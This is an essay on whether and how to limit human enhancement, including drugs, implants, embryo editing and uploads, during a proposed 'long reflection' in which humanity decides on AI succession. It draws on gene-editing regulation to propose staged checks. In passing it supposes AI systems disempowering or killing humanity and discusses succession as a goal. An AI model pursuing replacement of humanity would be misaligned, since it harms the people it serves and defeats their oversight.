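# Limits on Human Enhancement While Humanity Decides About AI Succession

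## Why enhancing the deliberators could decide the question in advance

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or far longer, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), brought the idea to a wide readership. One choice humanity would face during this period is AI succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the beings who shape the future, whether or not any humans survive. Here, "the verdict" means the decision for or against succession, and "the deliberators" are the people whose reasoning and votes produce it.

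Such a long period gives the deliberators time to change themselves. Some may use drugs, implants or gene editing to raise their intelligence or alter their motives. Others may become uploads, people whose minds run as emulations of their brains on computers. If these changes affect how people feel about handing the future to machines, the choice of which changes to make could decide the outcome long before the vote.

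### What the long reflection is for, and what would wait

*What is existential security?* quotes the three phases of Ord's strategy for humanity from his book: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It has to come early because even a tiny yearly risk practically guarantees disaster eventually if it never falls.

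*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, reproduces Ord's account of what people would then be looking for. If moral questions have true answers, he wants the truth about which future is best. If they don't, he wants whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or, if they wouldn't converge, the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, MichaelA (2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a delay he thought trivial for a civilisation that may last billions of years.

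Nobody has a firm view of how long the long reflection should last. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from a 2019 research agenda, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. In later comments on Wei Dai's (2026) post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord called thousands of years ideal and put the upper bound at millions, after which delay would start to lose us appreciable fractions of the future. *For A Deep Reflection* argues for a much shorter period, because once AI can do the thinking, a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in a thousand.

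The delay would cover much less than the name suggests. Ord wrote in the same comments that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology. They want to delay radical steps. His examples are building superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) and spreading humanity through the galaxy. Ordinary life, science and politics would continue. He places the whole period before superintelligence, partly because he sees no need for humanity to risk building it first.

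Supporters have mostly treated enhancement as an aid to thinking that can go ahead, rather than a radical step that should wait. The 2019 agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute described the reflection as proceeding "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". In interviews collected by MichaelA, MacAskill called a higher IQ "strictly good", all else equal, and listed a better capacity for empathy alongside it. He also hoped that "intellectually augmented people" with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) again counts intelligence among the goods that rational people want whatever else they want. By contrast, the critics Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, as summarized on the EA Forum, count cognitive enhancement among the irreversible decisions that humanity would have to make just to become safe enough to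 reflect.

MacAskill's qualifier "everything else being equal" matters a great deal, because a treatment can improve a faculty by anyone's standard and still push a person towards one side. For example, someone who comes to feel more for other minds will probably give more weight to the interests of AI systems, if those systems seem able to suffer or flourish, and the decision about succession depends partly on that weight. Someone whose sympathy deepens only for family and friends may lean the other way, even though their ability to empathise has also improved.

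### Who argues for succession, and who against

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, has written an essay that presents a worthy successor as the purpose of building general AI. His interview series "Worthy Successor" is about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on the series, resisted this framing. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he treats AI as a set of tools that might make people clearer thinkers and better philosophers. On this view, a wiser civilisation should succeed the present one, and machines don't need to replace people.

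The disagreement is about whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that if AI systems disempowered or killed humanity, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. There would be a civilisation either way, so anyone who calls that outcome bad in the long run has to judge the AI civilisation to be the worse of the two. He suspects that most readers do.

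The deliberators would be comparing two kinds of civilisation, and their judgement would depend largely on whether they care about particular people and traditions, happiness wherever it occurs, or the survival of something recognisably human. What counts as human is also unsettled. Ord said in *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, that he had thought less about personal identity than about how radical a change would have to be before "it's no longer humanity". If people became uploads and rewrote their own motives, they might already be partway to succession before they had voted on it.

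### Too flawed to decide, and changed by the cure

The strongest case for altering the deliberators at all is in Dai's post. Dai objects that proposals to pause AI development leave the purpose of the pause unstated, and that the phrase "long reflection" suggests people have only lacked time to think. Dai thinks the problem is that humans are themselves unsafe, both as builders and overseers of powerful AI and as the standard for aligning it.

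Dai supports this view with a long list of problems. Every major moral theory has serious flaws. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't notice it; Dai's examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Much of everyday morality works as a status game that penalises careful thought. Competition for power and rank drives a huge part of human behaviour, yet almost nobody reasons about it openly when planning the future. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments lead people astray. Nobody understands what philosophy is well enough to say how to fix these problems.

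Dai adds that these flaws look hard to fix even with AI assistance or intelligence enhancement, so the post is not a simple argument for making humans smarter. If Dai is right, raising intelligence would leave most of the problem unsolved, and a complete fix would have to change motives, including vanity, credulity and the desire for status. Dai's hope is that humans, who have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time, will preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

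Ord agreed with nearly all of it. He described Dai's list as highlighting "how we would have to be changed" during a long reflection, and saw the two proposals as parts of one thing. He also doubted that the process should have a formal structure, noting that philosophy had none over the last three thousand years and that trying to impose one could raise the chance of getting stuck in a trap. He expects traps to move slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. Dai is less sure, and thinks humanity becomes secure only once the correction has largely succeeded, because flawed people can go off course early in the process or stop it too soon out of collective overconfidence.

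Ord's confidence that traps take hold slowly looks weakest in the case of enhancement. A bad philosophy may take generations to spread, and it reaches people with other habits of mind as it does. A popular implant could reach half a population in a decade and give every user the same blind spot. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* credits past moral progress to ideas passing through a network of people who each miss different things and can point out each other's errors. Enhancing everyone in the same way would reduce that variety, even if each person reasoned better than before.

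Keeping the deliberators as they are is also a way of choosing the answer. The same commenter suggested, half seriously, tying the outcome to humanity's values as of 2026, on the theory that if nearly everyone later adopts values that people of 2026 would hate, a fanatical ideology has probably taken over society. But the commenter then recognised that earlier civilisations with such a rule would have made the obedience of wives permanent. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally committed but thought slavery was a precondition for some people having good lives.

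To some extent, all learning has this problem. The commenter observes that someone who sets out to learn everything relevant before settling on an ethics must still read world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy in some order, and each will affect how they understand the next. People don't treat this as a reason to restrict reading. But enhancement can change a person's judgment directly and quickly, without giving them reasons, and perhaps in a way they won't want to undo afterwards.

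### Why approval after the change proves little

In a hypothetical case, a schoolteacher named Ines opposes AI succession because she believes that machines have no experiences, and that a future without people would therefore contain nobody for whom anything could go well. She takes a treatment that sharpens her memory and reasoning. Five years later, she favours succession. When asked whether she regrets the treatment, she says she is grateful for it and embarrassed by her old opinion.

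Two histories would fit this change. In the first, Ines used her better memory to work through the research on machine minds and came to think her premise was false. She can explain her reasoning well enough that her unenhanced sister follows most of the steps. This is moral learning, a change in values that comes from better understanding. In the second, the treatment had an unmeasured side effect that loosened her attachment to particular people and places. The thought of humanity ending stopped hurting before she had arguments for her new view. Ines would have refused the treatment had she known. This is value drift, a change in what someone cares about that they would have rejected beforehand and that better understanding does not explain.

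Both halves of that definition are necessary. Many slaveholders would have rejected in advance the values that abolitionists later taught them, so prior rejection alone would condemn much moral progress. Excluding such cases depends on the second half, whether understanding explains the change. Neither Ines nor an outsider can easily check this, because she feels the same gratitude in both histories and expresses it in the same words.

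An example in the comments on Dai's post illustrates the problem. Someone asks you for the prime factors of a very large number. You find 2 and 7, then give up after searching for a century. The questioner suggests another factor, and you learn from it by checking that it divides the number and revising your answer. The questioner then hypnotizes you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and when you wake you thank them for the information, as if you had learned this too.

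Another participant objected that factorisation has an answer that does not depend on how anyone looks for it, whereas on some views of ethics the right values are whatever a suitable process of reflection delivers. This is a fair objection, and it affects how much anyone can ask of a safeguard. If there are moral facts, an enhanced person may be closer to them or further away, and others might hope to find out which. If there are none, the complaint against Ines's second history has to be that the process of change bypassed her judgement. The pocketwatch case still applies on both views, because thanking the hypnotist does not count as evidence on either.

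One person like Ines is a private matter, but a few billion could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be undone, whether or not anyone chose it. In 2022 MacAskill wrote mainly about value lock-in, which he defined, as quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. His later essay adds the case where those in power are able to change course but never want to. He calls some preferences self-protective, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and also wanting to keep that desire. Once people can edit their own motives, he expects some to make their religion or party loyalty permanent, and he expects social pressure to push others towards unshakeable versions of whatever the prevailing morality demands. If enough deliberators did this with their views on succession,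 people would still have the means to reverse the decision, but nobody would want to.

### The test, and four routes to a foregone verdict

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a definition that makes it easier to detect when enhancement has decided the question in advance. As Forethought reports it, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty after it. For example, suppose forecasters put the chance of a verdict for succession at 50 per cent, then raise it to 95 per cent after learning only that most deliberators have taken a certain treatment. If these invented figures were real, the treatment would have largely determined the verdict.

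A defender might answer that the treatment lets people see what is true. But anyone who believed that, and predicted that treated people would favour succession, would already have a reason to favour it without the treatment. A change of view is suspect when we can predict its direction but not the reasons for it.

Any rule about enhancement therefore fails if enhanced people could still settle the verdict by means other than reasons that everyone else can examine. They could do this in four ways. The list is a reconstruction, mostly from writing on lock-in.

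Enhanced people could become the majority of the judges without anyone planning it. If one unenhanced person in a thousand chose enhancement each year, and children followed their parents, the enhanced would outnumber the rest in just under 700 years, early in a 10,000-year reflection. Uploads could become the majority far faster by copying themselves. A thousand uploads who doubled their number every year would pass ten billion in the twenty-fourth year. Both calculations use made-up rates, and the second assumes that each copy gets a vote and that there are enough computers to run them all. MacAskill imagines a deliberate case, in which Stalin uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

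Enhanced people could decide the question by persuading everyone else. Persuasion is the purpose of a reflection, and a rule that stopped enhanced people from arguing would throw away whatever they had learned. But Dai's list includes the ease with which plausible arguments lead people astray, and a mind well above the human range might make a bad case for or against succession that no ordinary person could fault. *Reading List Preview* also raises the concern that people who have reflected for a long time may come to see disagreement as a mere lack of reflection, and lose sympathy with those who disagree. Unenhanced people could then keep their votes while everyone, including them, stopped thinking their reasons were worth answering.

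Enhanced people could make changes that no later vote could undo. The standard example is space settlement. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would power small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If a faction of fast-running uploads launched early, the deliberators would no longer control the future they were debating. Less dramatic changes would have the same effect, such as creating an economy that only enhanced minds know how to run, or building and switching on the successor AI itself.

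Enhanced people could also rewrite the safeguards. Ord suggests, in passages that MichaelA quotes, that humanity should avoid locking in even its protections too tightly. He would make them amendable, as constitutions are, but only over a very high bar, such as a large supermajority. That is sensible as long as meeting the bar requires agreement among different kinds of people, which it would not if the enhanced became the supermajority. They could also gain control gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then uses the twenty to gain forty. A permitted exception to an enhancement rule could grow in the same way, with each cohort of reviewers a little more altered than the one that admitted it.

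The four routes reinforce one another. A group that grows in number gains power over the rules, the rules determine who may launch or build, and success along any route is persuasive. But an enhanced majority might also vote for succession and be right to, because its members have learned something true. A safeguard that blocked all four routes by keeping everyone ignorant would pass the test but serve humanity badly, so the rules have to allow moral learning while preventing drift from deciding the question.

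### Four safeguards from scattered sources

Four kinds of safeguard recur in discussions of the problem, though no single published scheme seems to join them.

- Enhance people gradually and reversibly, with a check on the results of each level before anyone moves to the next and a way back for those who have gone ahead.
- Leave a reference population unenhanced, so that there is someone to compare the enhanced with and a reserve of judges if the comparison goes badly.
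- Give earlier selves a veto, so that a person can forbid in advance certain changes to their later self even if that later self would welcome them.
- Keep enhancement voluntary, which means protecting people from economic and social pressure as well as from outright force.

Of these safeguards, staged trials and comparison groups come from medicine, advance refusals from medical and psychiatric law, consent rules from research ethics, and the idea of restoring a stored copy of a mind from speculation about uploads. Hardly any of them began as a way to protect a decision about the future of the species, and a safeguard that protects one patient from one bad treatment may do little against a slow change in who the voters are. All four also assume that someone can say which changes count as enhancement and can stop people who go ahead without permission.

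## Deciding which changes need permission and who enforces it

Enhancement has to be defined before anyone can license it, and the changes it might include have little in common. Some raise ability and others alter what a person wants. Uploading would also make it possible to run the same person faster or in many copies. Some effects pass to the user's children, who had no say.

### What people can change so far

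The table sorts the main kinds of change by what they alter, whether children inherit them, and how far the technology had come by late 2026.

| Change | What it alters | Do children inherit it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and training | Ability | No | Everyday use |
| Drugs | Ability, motivation or both | No | Everyday use, with modest gains for healthy people |
| Embryo selection | The next generation's traits | Yes | Clinics offer it, mainly to avoid disease |
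| Embryo editing | The next generation's traits | Yes | Works in some laboratory experiments, unsafe for pregnancy |
| Brain implants | Ability or motivation | No | Patients only |
| Uploading | Possibly everything | Copies would inherit the whole mind | Speculative |
| Copying or speeding up uploads | Number and speed | Copies would inherit the whole mind | Speculative |

Few people would want to license tools and training. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord hopes people will develop "lots of narrower and safer tools" instead of superintelligence, and gives Wikipedia, Mathematica and theorem provers as examples.

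Drugs are harder to classify. Stimulants such as modafinil improve healthy people's attention modestly at best, but some ordinary medicines strongly affect motives. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, cause compulsive gambling in some patients. Brain implants vary in the same way. Devices from companies such as Neuralink and Synchron let paralysed people control a computer by thought, which restores an ability most people have. But researchers have also tried treating severe depression with implanted electrodes, which are meant to change the patient's motivation.

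Embryo selection and embryo editing both start with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Selection chooses among embryos the parents could have had anyway, whereas editing can introduce a variant that neither parent carries.

The best recent evidence on embryo editing comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, which published its results in *Nature* in September 2026. The team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, whereas the original CRISPR method cuts both strands. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), they targeted one gene that affects cholesterol and two that help make haemoglobin, and followed the embryos for six or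 seven days. In some experiments every cell carried the intended change and development looked normal. But the editor also made unpredictable changes elsewhere, including some large deletions, and left some embryos as mosaics, with DNA that differed from cell to cell. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo could be badly damaged even if the sample looked normal. Egli concludes that nobody can yet edit embryos safely in the clinic.

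Uploading is much further away. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate a brain.

### Three places to draw the line

Doctors and regulators are most familiar with the line between treatment and enhancement. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, describe how the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong used it in 2015. He would have allowed gene editing in patients' body cells and laboratory research on embryos, but prohibited genetic enhancement and the birth of gene-edited babies. In 2017, the US National Academies suggested that such births might eventually be acceptable for certain serious diseases.

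The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to apply to an embryo because there isn't yet a patient to treat. In a 2018 report quoted by Undark, Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics called the embryo "a possible person" and compared editing to infertility treatment, since it would give parents a related child without a condition they wish to avoid. That year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose CCR5 gene he had tried to disable when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The gene was normal, so the edit could be called prevention, like a vaccine, or a new ability that most people lack. Experiments on mice had also linked the loss of CCR5 to better memory, so the edit might have been an unintended cognitive enhancement as well.

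The line between treatment and enhancement doesn't reliably identify the changes that could affect humanity's decision about AI succession. Dopamine agonists would pass as treatment even though they change what some patients want. HIV resistance might count as enhancement even though it has no obvious bearing on the decision.

A regulator worried mainly about value drift might instead require permission for any change to motivation. That would catch the gamblers, but also antidepressants, which are supposed to make people want things again. More seriously, an upload wouldn't need permission to make a thousand copies of itself or to run a thousand times faster than a human brain, because neither changes its motives. Yet copying could change who has the majority if copies had votes.

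A third option is a ceiling, which would permit any change that leaves a person within the range that unaltered humans already cover. This would prevent anyone from becoming so persuasive that ordinary people couldn't find the flaw in a bad argument. It would probably allow HIV resistance, because about one in a hundred people of northern European descent inherit two copies of a variant that disables CCR5. (The variants He produced were new ones, so his own experiment would have needed a closer look.)

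But the ceiling applies to individuals, so it doesn't prevent a shift across the whole population that could change a vote. Suppose a popular treatment makes its users as deferential to authority as the most deferential tenth of people are today. Every user would stay within the human range and so comply with the rule, but if nine in ten deliberators took it, the group would become far easier to lead.

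Each line catches something that the others miss, which suggests combining them. The following version is a reconstruction that no author seems to have proposed. A change would need permission if it met any of these conditions:

- It alters motivation, either by design or as a side effect that trials detect.
- It takes an ability beyond the range of unaltered people.
- Children or copies would inherit it, or it would make an upload run faster.
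- So many deliberators use it that a shared flaw could swing the verdict.

Permission could cover a whole class of changes. For example, a regulator could approve antidepressants in general and monitor them for unexpected effects, so that patients would not have to apply individually. The last condition needs a threshold, perhaps a tenth of the deliberators, though any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. The condition is still worth having because no other condition would catch the deference treatment if its side effects went unnoticed.

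### Why nobody can write the whole rule in advance

Even a combined rule has trouble with slow growth. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* ("fooming" is slang for runaway self-improvement by AI), the LessWrong author kh proposes a reserve where people could live without advanced AI, then asks what should count as being free of it. People might add technological components to their brains a few at a time until the components did more of the thinking than the original parts, even though no single addition would look like the arrival of an AI.

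kh would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent if they do so "extremely slowly+carefully+thoughtfully", but admits that it seems "difficult/impossible" to spell out a ban ahead of time that allows this. The concession matters because kh supports such a ban and has every reason to want a clear wording.

kh suggests two ways to live with the problem. One is to leave the rule vague, since the AI that enforces the ban would have to make many subtle judgements anyway. That would be an awkward arrangement during a long reflection, because an AI would be deciding which humans may change before they vote on whether AI should succeed them. The other is to limit the ban to 100 or 1,000 years, so that its terms only have to keep making sense for that long.

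A time limit on the rule looks more promising. Each generation could rewrite the definitions for technologies it understands, so the rule would only need to make sense until the next revision. But opponents could wait for the rule to expire, which is already possible with embryo editing.

### What restraint on embryo editing has achieved

Heritable genome editing means starting a pregnancy using an embryo, egg or sperm with deliberately altered DNA. It is a useful precedent because much of the world has held back from it for years, without a global treaty and before the technology was ready.

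The early rules did not prevent He Jiankui's experiment. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines already prohibited using edited embryos for reproduction, and that the institution's own ethics committee failed to follow the regulations. In December 2019, a court sentenced He to three years in prison under a law against practising medicine without a licence. China later amended its civil and criminal codes to forbid implanting edited embryos. In a talk summarised in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely said that He was out of prison and doing gene-editing research again, without support from the Chinese government.

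In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and other scientists called for a mild moratorium. Countries would keep the right to make their own decisions but "voluntarily commit" not to approve clinical use until they had met certain conditions, as quoted in BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed but did not endorse a moratorium.

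National laws were stricter. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. In the United States, the main barrier is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for roughly a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any study that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

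A firmer call came in 2025, when three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists ways to enforce it. Governments would strengthen their legal bans, institutions would deny money and academic credit to scientists who went ahead, and suppliers would restrict equipment and materials. The same groups repeated the call in November, after reports of commercial projects. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they also ask for safety data from several generations of primates before anyone proceeds, and for international cooperation against medical tourism.

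This restraint has achieved a good deal. In the eight years since He Jiankui's announcement, no government has approved an edited pregnancy, and the only edited children known to have been born are the twins and a third child from his experiment. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider has "held a line" while people discuss whether the pause should become permanent.

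But this restraint has required little sacrifice. The technology is still unsafe, and hardly anyone needs it to avoid disease, since most couples at risk can screen their embryos instead. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, described in Undark, found that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. The number could be larger elsewhere, including perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who would be certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. Still, countries' restraint so far is weak evidence of how long they would resist a safe way to have cleverer children.

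Some companies are already interested in that market. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that because screening already prevents most genetic disease, "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. Many researchers doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing, so these companies may not achieve their aims for a long time. But they are already challenging the line between treatment and enhancement, before even the treatments are ready.

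Companies also have several ways around the rules:

- **Going abroad.** Undark cites a report that the startup Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos overseas within 12 to 24 months, whereas the organisations behind the moratorium expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.
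- **Changing the law at home.** NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the American rules. Manhattan Genomics, a startup that closed in March 2026, openly campaigned to revise the spending rider. Congress could also simply fail to renew it.
- **Using another law.** Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. But according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal ban. Those laws give some patients access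 to experimental treatments that regulators haven't approved.

Official positions have softened too. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The WHO published a governance framework the same year and recommended reviewing progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no such review by the end of 2025.

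People can read even safety research as encouragement. Egli expects his team's findings to discourage clinical use because they clearly demonstrate the risks. But when the work first appeared as a preprint, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*).

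### Asking humanity for permission

The health-law scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), a treaty banning reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes. In their view, altering the species concerns everyone, so no scientist, company or country has the authority to do it without permission from a body that represents the whole world. They also feared violence between altered and unaltered people, which could begin if the altered came to see everyone else as inferior or if the unaltered attacked first.

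Their principle suits the long reflection well, since the verdict on succession would also bind everyone, but the list of banned techniques is a poorer fit because an implant that changes its user's loyalties isn't heritable, and copying an upload resembles cloning without involving an embryo. South Africa's National Health Act shows how much such wording can matter. It forbids manipulating genetic material "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". In *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves heritable editing legal, because an edited child isn't a genetic duplicate of anyone.

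South Africa's guidelines on heritable editing are a warning about making rules without broad public consent. The country's research ethics council adopted them in May 2024 after consulting few people outside research ethics committees. They allowed for clinical trials, with ministerial approval and long-term monitoring. Critics objected that the guidelines envisaged the birth of edited children, and the council repealed them in July 2025. Thaldar and colleagues think the safeguards were sound and that the critics misrepresented them, but they also think the narrow consultation made the guidelines easy to attack.

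Asking more people would not automatically produce a clear answer, because whoever writes the question could strongly influence the result. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, which Undark discusses, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth. In 16 of those countries, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although no treatment could exist without that research.

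Humanity's consent to a change means most before the change has spread. If most voters already have an implant, they are likely to judge it by standards that the implant helped to form. A world body would therefore have to decide early, when it knew least about the effects, or ask people who did not yet have the implant.

### Whether enforcement needs a world government

No such body exists. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* finds no comprehensive global treaty on the subject, only recommendations and guidance that depend on national governments to implement them. A long reflection would have to last for centuries, and its critics think the power needed to enforce it would defeat its purpose.

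In the long reflection, humanity is supposed to become safe first and make its large, irreversible decisions afterwards. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) objects that becoming safe may itself require such decisions. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Enhancement raises the same problem. If people must augment their minds to reflect well, or live far longer to stay committed to a project lasting 500 generations, they will have changed human nature before deciding whether they should. Stocker also expects cheating. A group that thought it could take the galaxy by moving first would have reason to break the agreement, and the more others expected this, the less reason they would have to comply. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could sustain the reflection.

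Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, is more concerned with small choices. People's decisions tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called "world government". People might also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

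Ord replied in 2026 that only radical technologies and choices would have to wait, and that many of them would not have to wait until the end of the reflection. Humanity would delay a technology that might pose an existential risk until it was confident that the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. It could then adopt the technologies it judged worth having. In passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that existential security needs only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

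This answers much of the objection for superintelligence and space settlement, which probably both require large projects that governments could find and inspect. It is less convincing for enhancement, which is closer to what Hanson describes. Millions of people could each make a modest, reversible choice and together produce a population that nobody planned. Ord's position on enhancement is also incomplete. In his book, he lists "genetically improving our biology" among the bold and potentially irreversible actions that require confidence beforehand, so embryo editing would presumably wait. But in his 2026 comments he doesn't say whether a popular drug or implant would count as radical.

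The record on genome editing gives him some support. Countries have kept edited births extremely rare without a world government, mostly through national laws and pressure from scientists. Regulators could similarly control other technologies through the places that provide them: fertility clinics for embryos, hospitals for implants, and scanning facilities and data centres for uploads. Drugs would be much harder to control, as a century of prohibition suggests. The proposed ten-year moratorium would also cover only a thousandth of a 10,000-year reflection. If a technology became safe, cheap and useful to whoever adopted it first, voluntary restraint might fail quickly.

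The power enforcers need therefore depends on how much damage a single violation could do. The three children from He's experiment are too few to change the result of a vote. Even if American clinics edited every IVF embryo, edited children would make up only 2.6 per cent of births at the 2023 rate. Uploads would leave much less room for error. If a thousand uploads doubled their number every year, as before, stopping all but one of them at the start would delay the ten-billionth copy by only about ten years.

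## Enhancing in small stages with a check at each one

Permission rules specify who may change and in what way, but not how far anyone may go at once or what must happen before they go further. One answer is to keep every step small and follow it with a stage check, a review that the results of one level of enhancement must pass before anyone moves to the next.

### How a stage would work

No author seems to have written out the whole procedure for human enhancement, so this version is a reconstruction. It follows the layout of a medical trial and takes several parts from writing about AI.

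1. A few volunteers make a small change, such as taking a drug that improves working memory by a tenth. A similar group gets the same teaching, reading and free time, but no drug.
2. Both groups wait long enough for slow effects to appear.
3. Testers measure what the volunteers can now do, and whether their values and behaviour have moved further than the untreated group's.
4. People still at the previous level decide whether to approve the change, repeat the trial with more volunteers, or abandon it.
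5. If they approve, more people may make the change, and a trial of the next one can begin.

The untreated group helps the testers judge why Ines, the schoolteacher, came to favour AI succession after a treatment for memory and reasoning. If that group did the same reading and didn't change its mind, the testers would ask Ines and the other volunteers for their reasons and present them to the untreated people. If the argument persuades them too, it is probably moral learning, but it could be a persuasive mistake, so the testers should let critics attack it first. If the untreated people still aren't persuaded, either the volunteers' values have drifted or the argument is too hard to follow without the drug. A small step makes the second explanation less likely, because a patient listener taking notes should be able to follow an argument from someone with a tenth more working memory.

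Starting with a few volunteers limits the damage but makes rare harms easy to miss. Suppose a drug weakens the family attachments of one user in a hundred. A trial of 30 people has a 74 per cent chance of including nobody affected, and it takes about 300 people to bring that down to 5 per cent. So the groups have to grow gradually even when nothing has gone wrong. Michael Bukatin's *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (2024) recommends something similar for software that rewrites itself. Its operators would put a new component into a few running copies, spread it slowly, and keep some older generations running unchanged. They could also run the component slowly at first, to give the rest of the system time to react. Reviewers could likewise hold an altered upload to human speed or below until it had passed its checks.

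The choice of volunteers also affects the result. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about enhancing people with brain implants, proposes choosing people with long records of helping others, skill at introspection and good reports from close friends and relatives. It also proposes enhancing them as a group, in case one person alone developed in a strange direction. A commenter adds that the volunteers should have kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. These are good qualities in someone about to become more powerful, but a treatment that is safe for unusually steady people may not be safe for everyone else, so later trials would need to include more typical users.

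Values are much harder to test than ability. The post presents a fairly hopeful view of testing them, because people can observe their own minds better than engineers can observe an AI's, and enhancement might improve their introspection. Some changes would be obvious to anyone, as with a patient the post describes who neglected her obligations so she could keep pressing the button on an electrode that gave her erotic pleasure. The post presents changes that leave people competent, such as a loss of empathy for those outside their own group, as more worrying. To find these, testers would have to watch how volunteers treat strangers and ask people who knew the volunteers before the enhancement, since the volunteers may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

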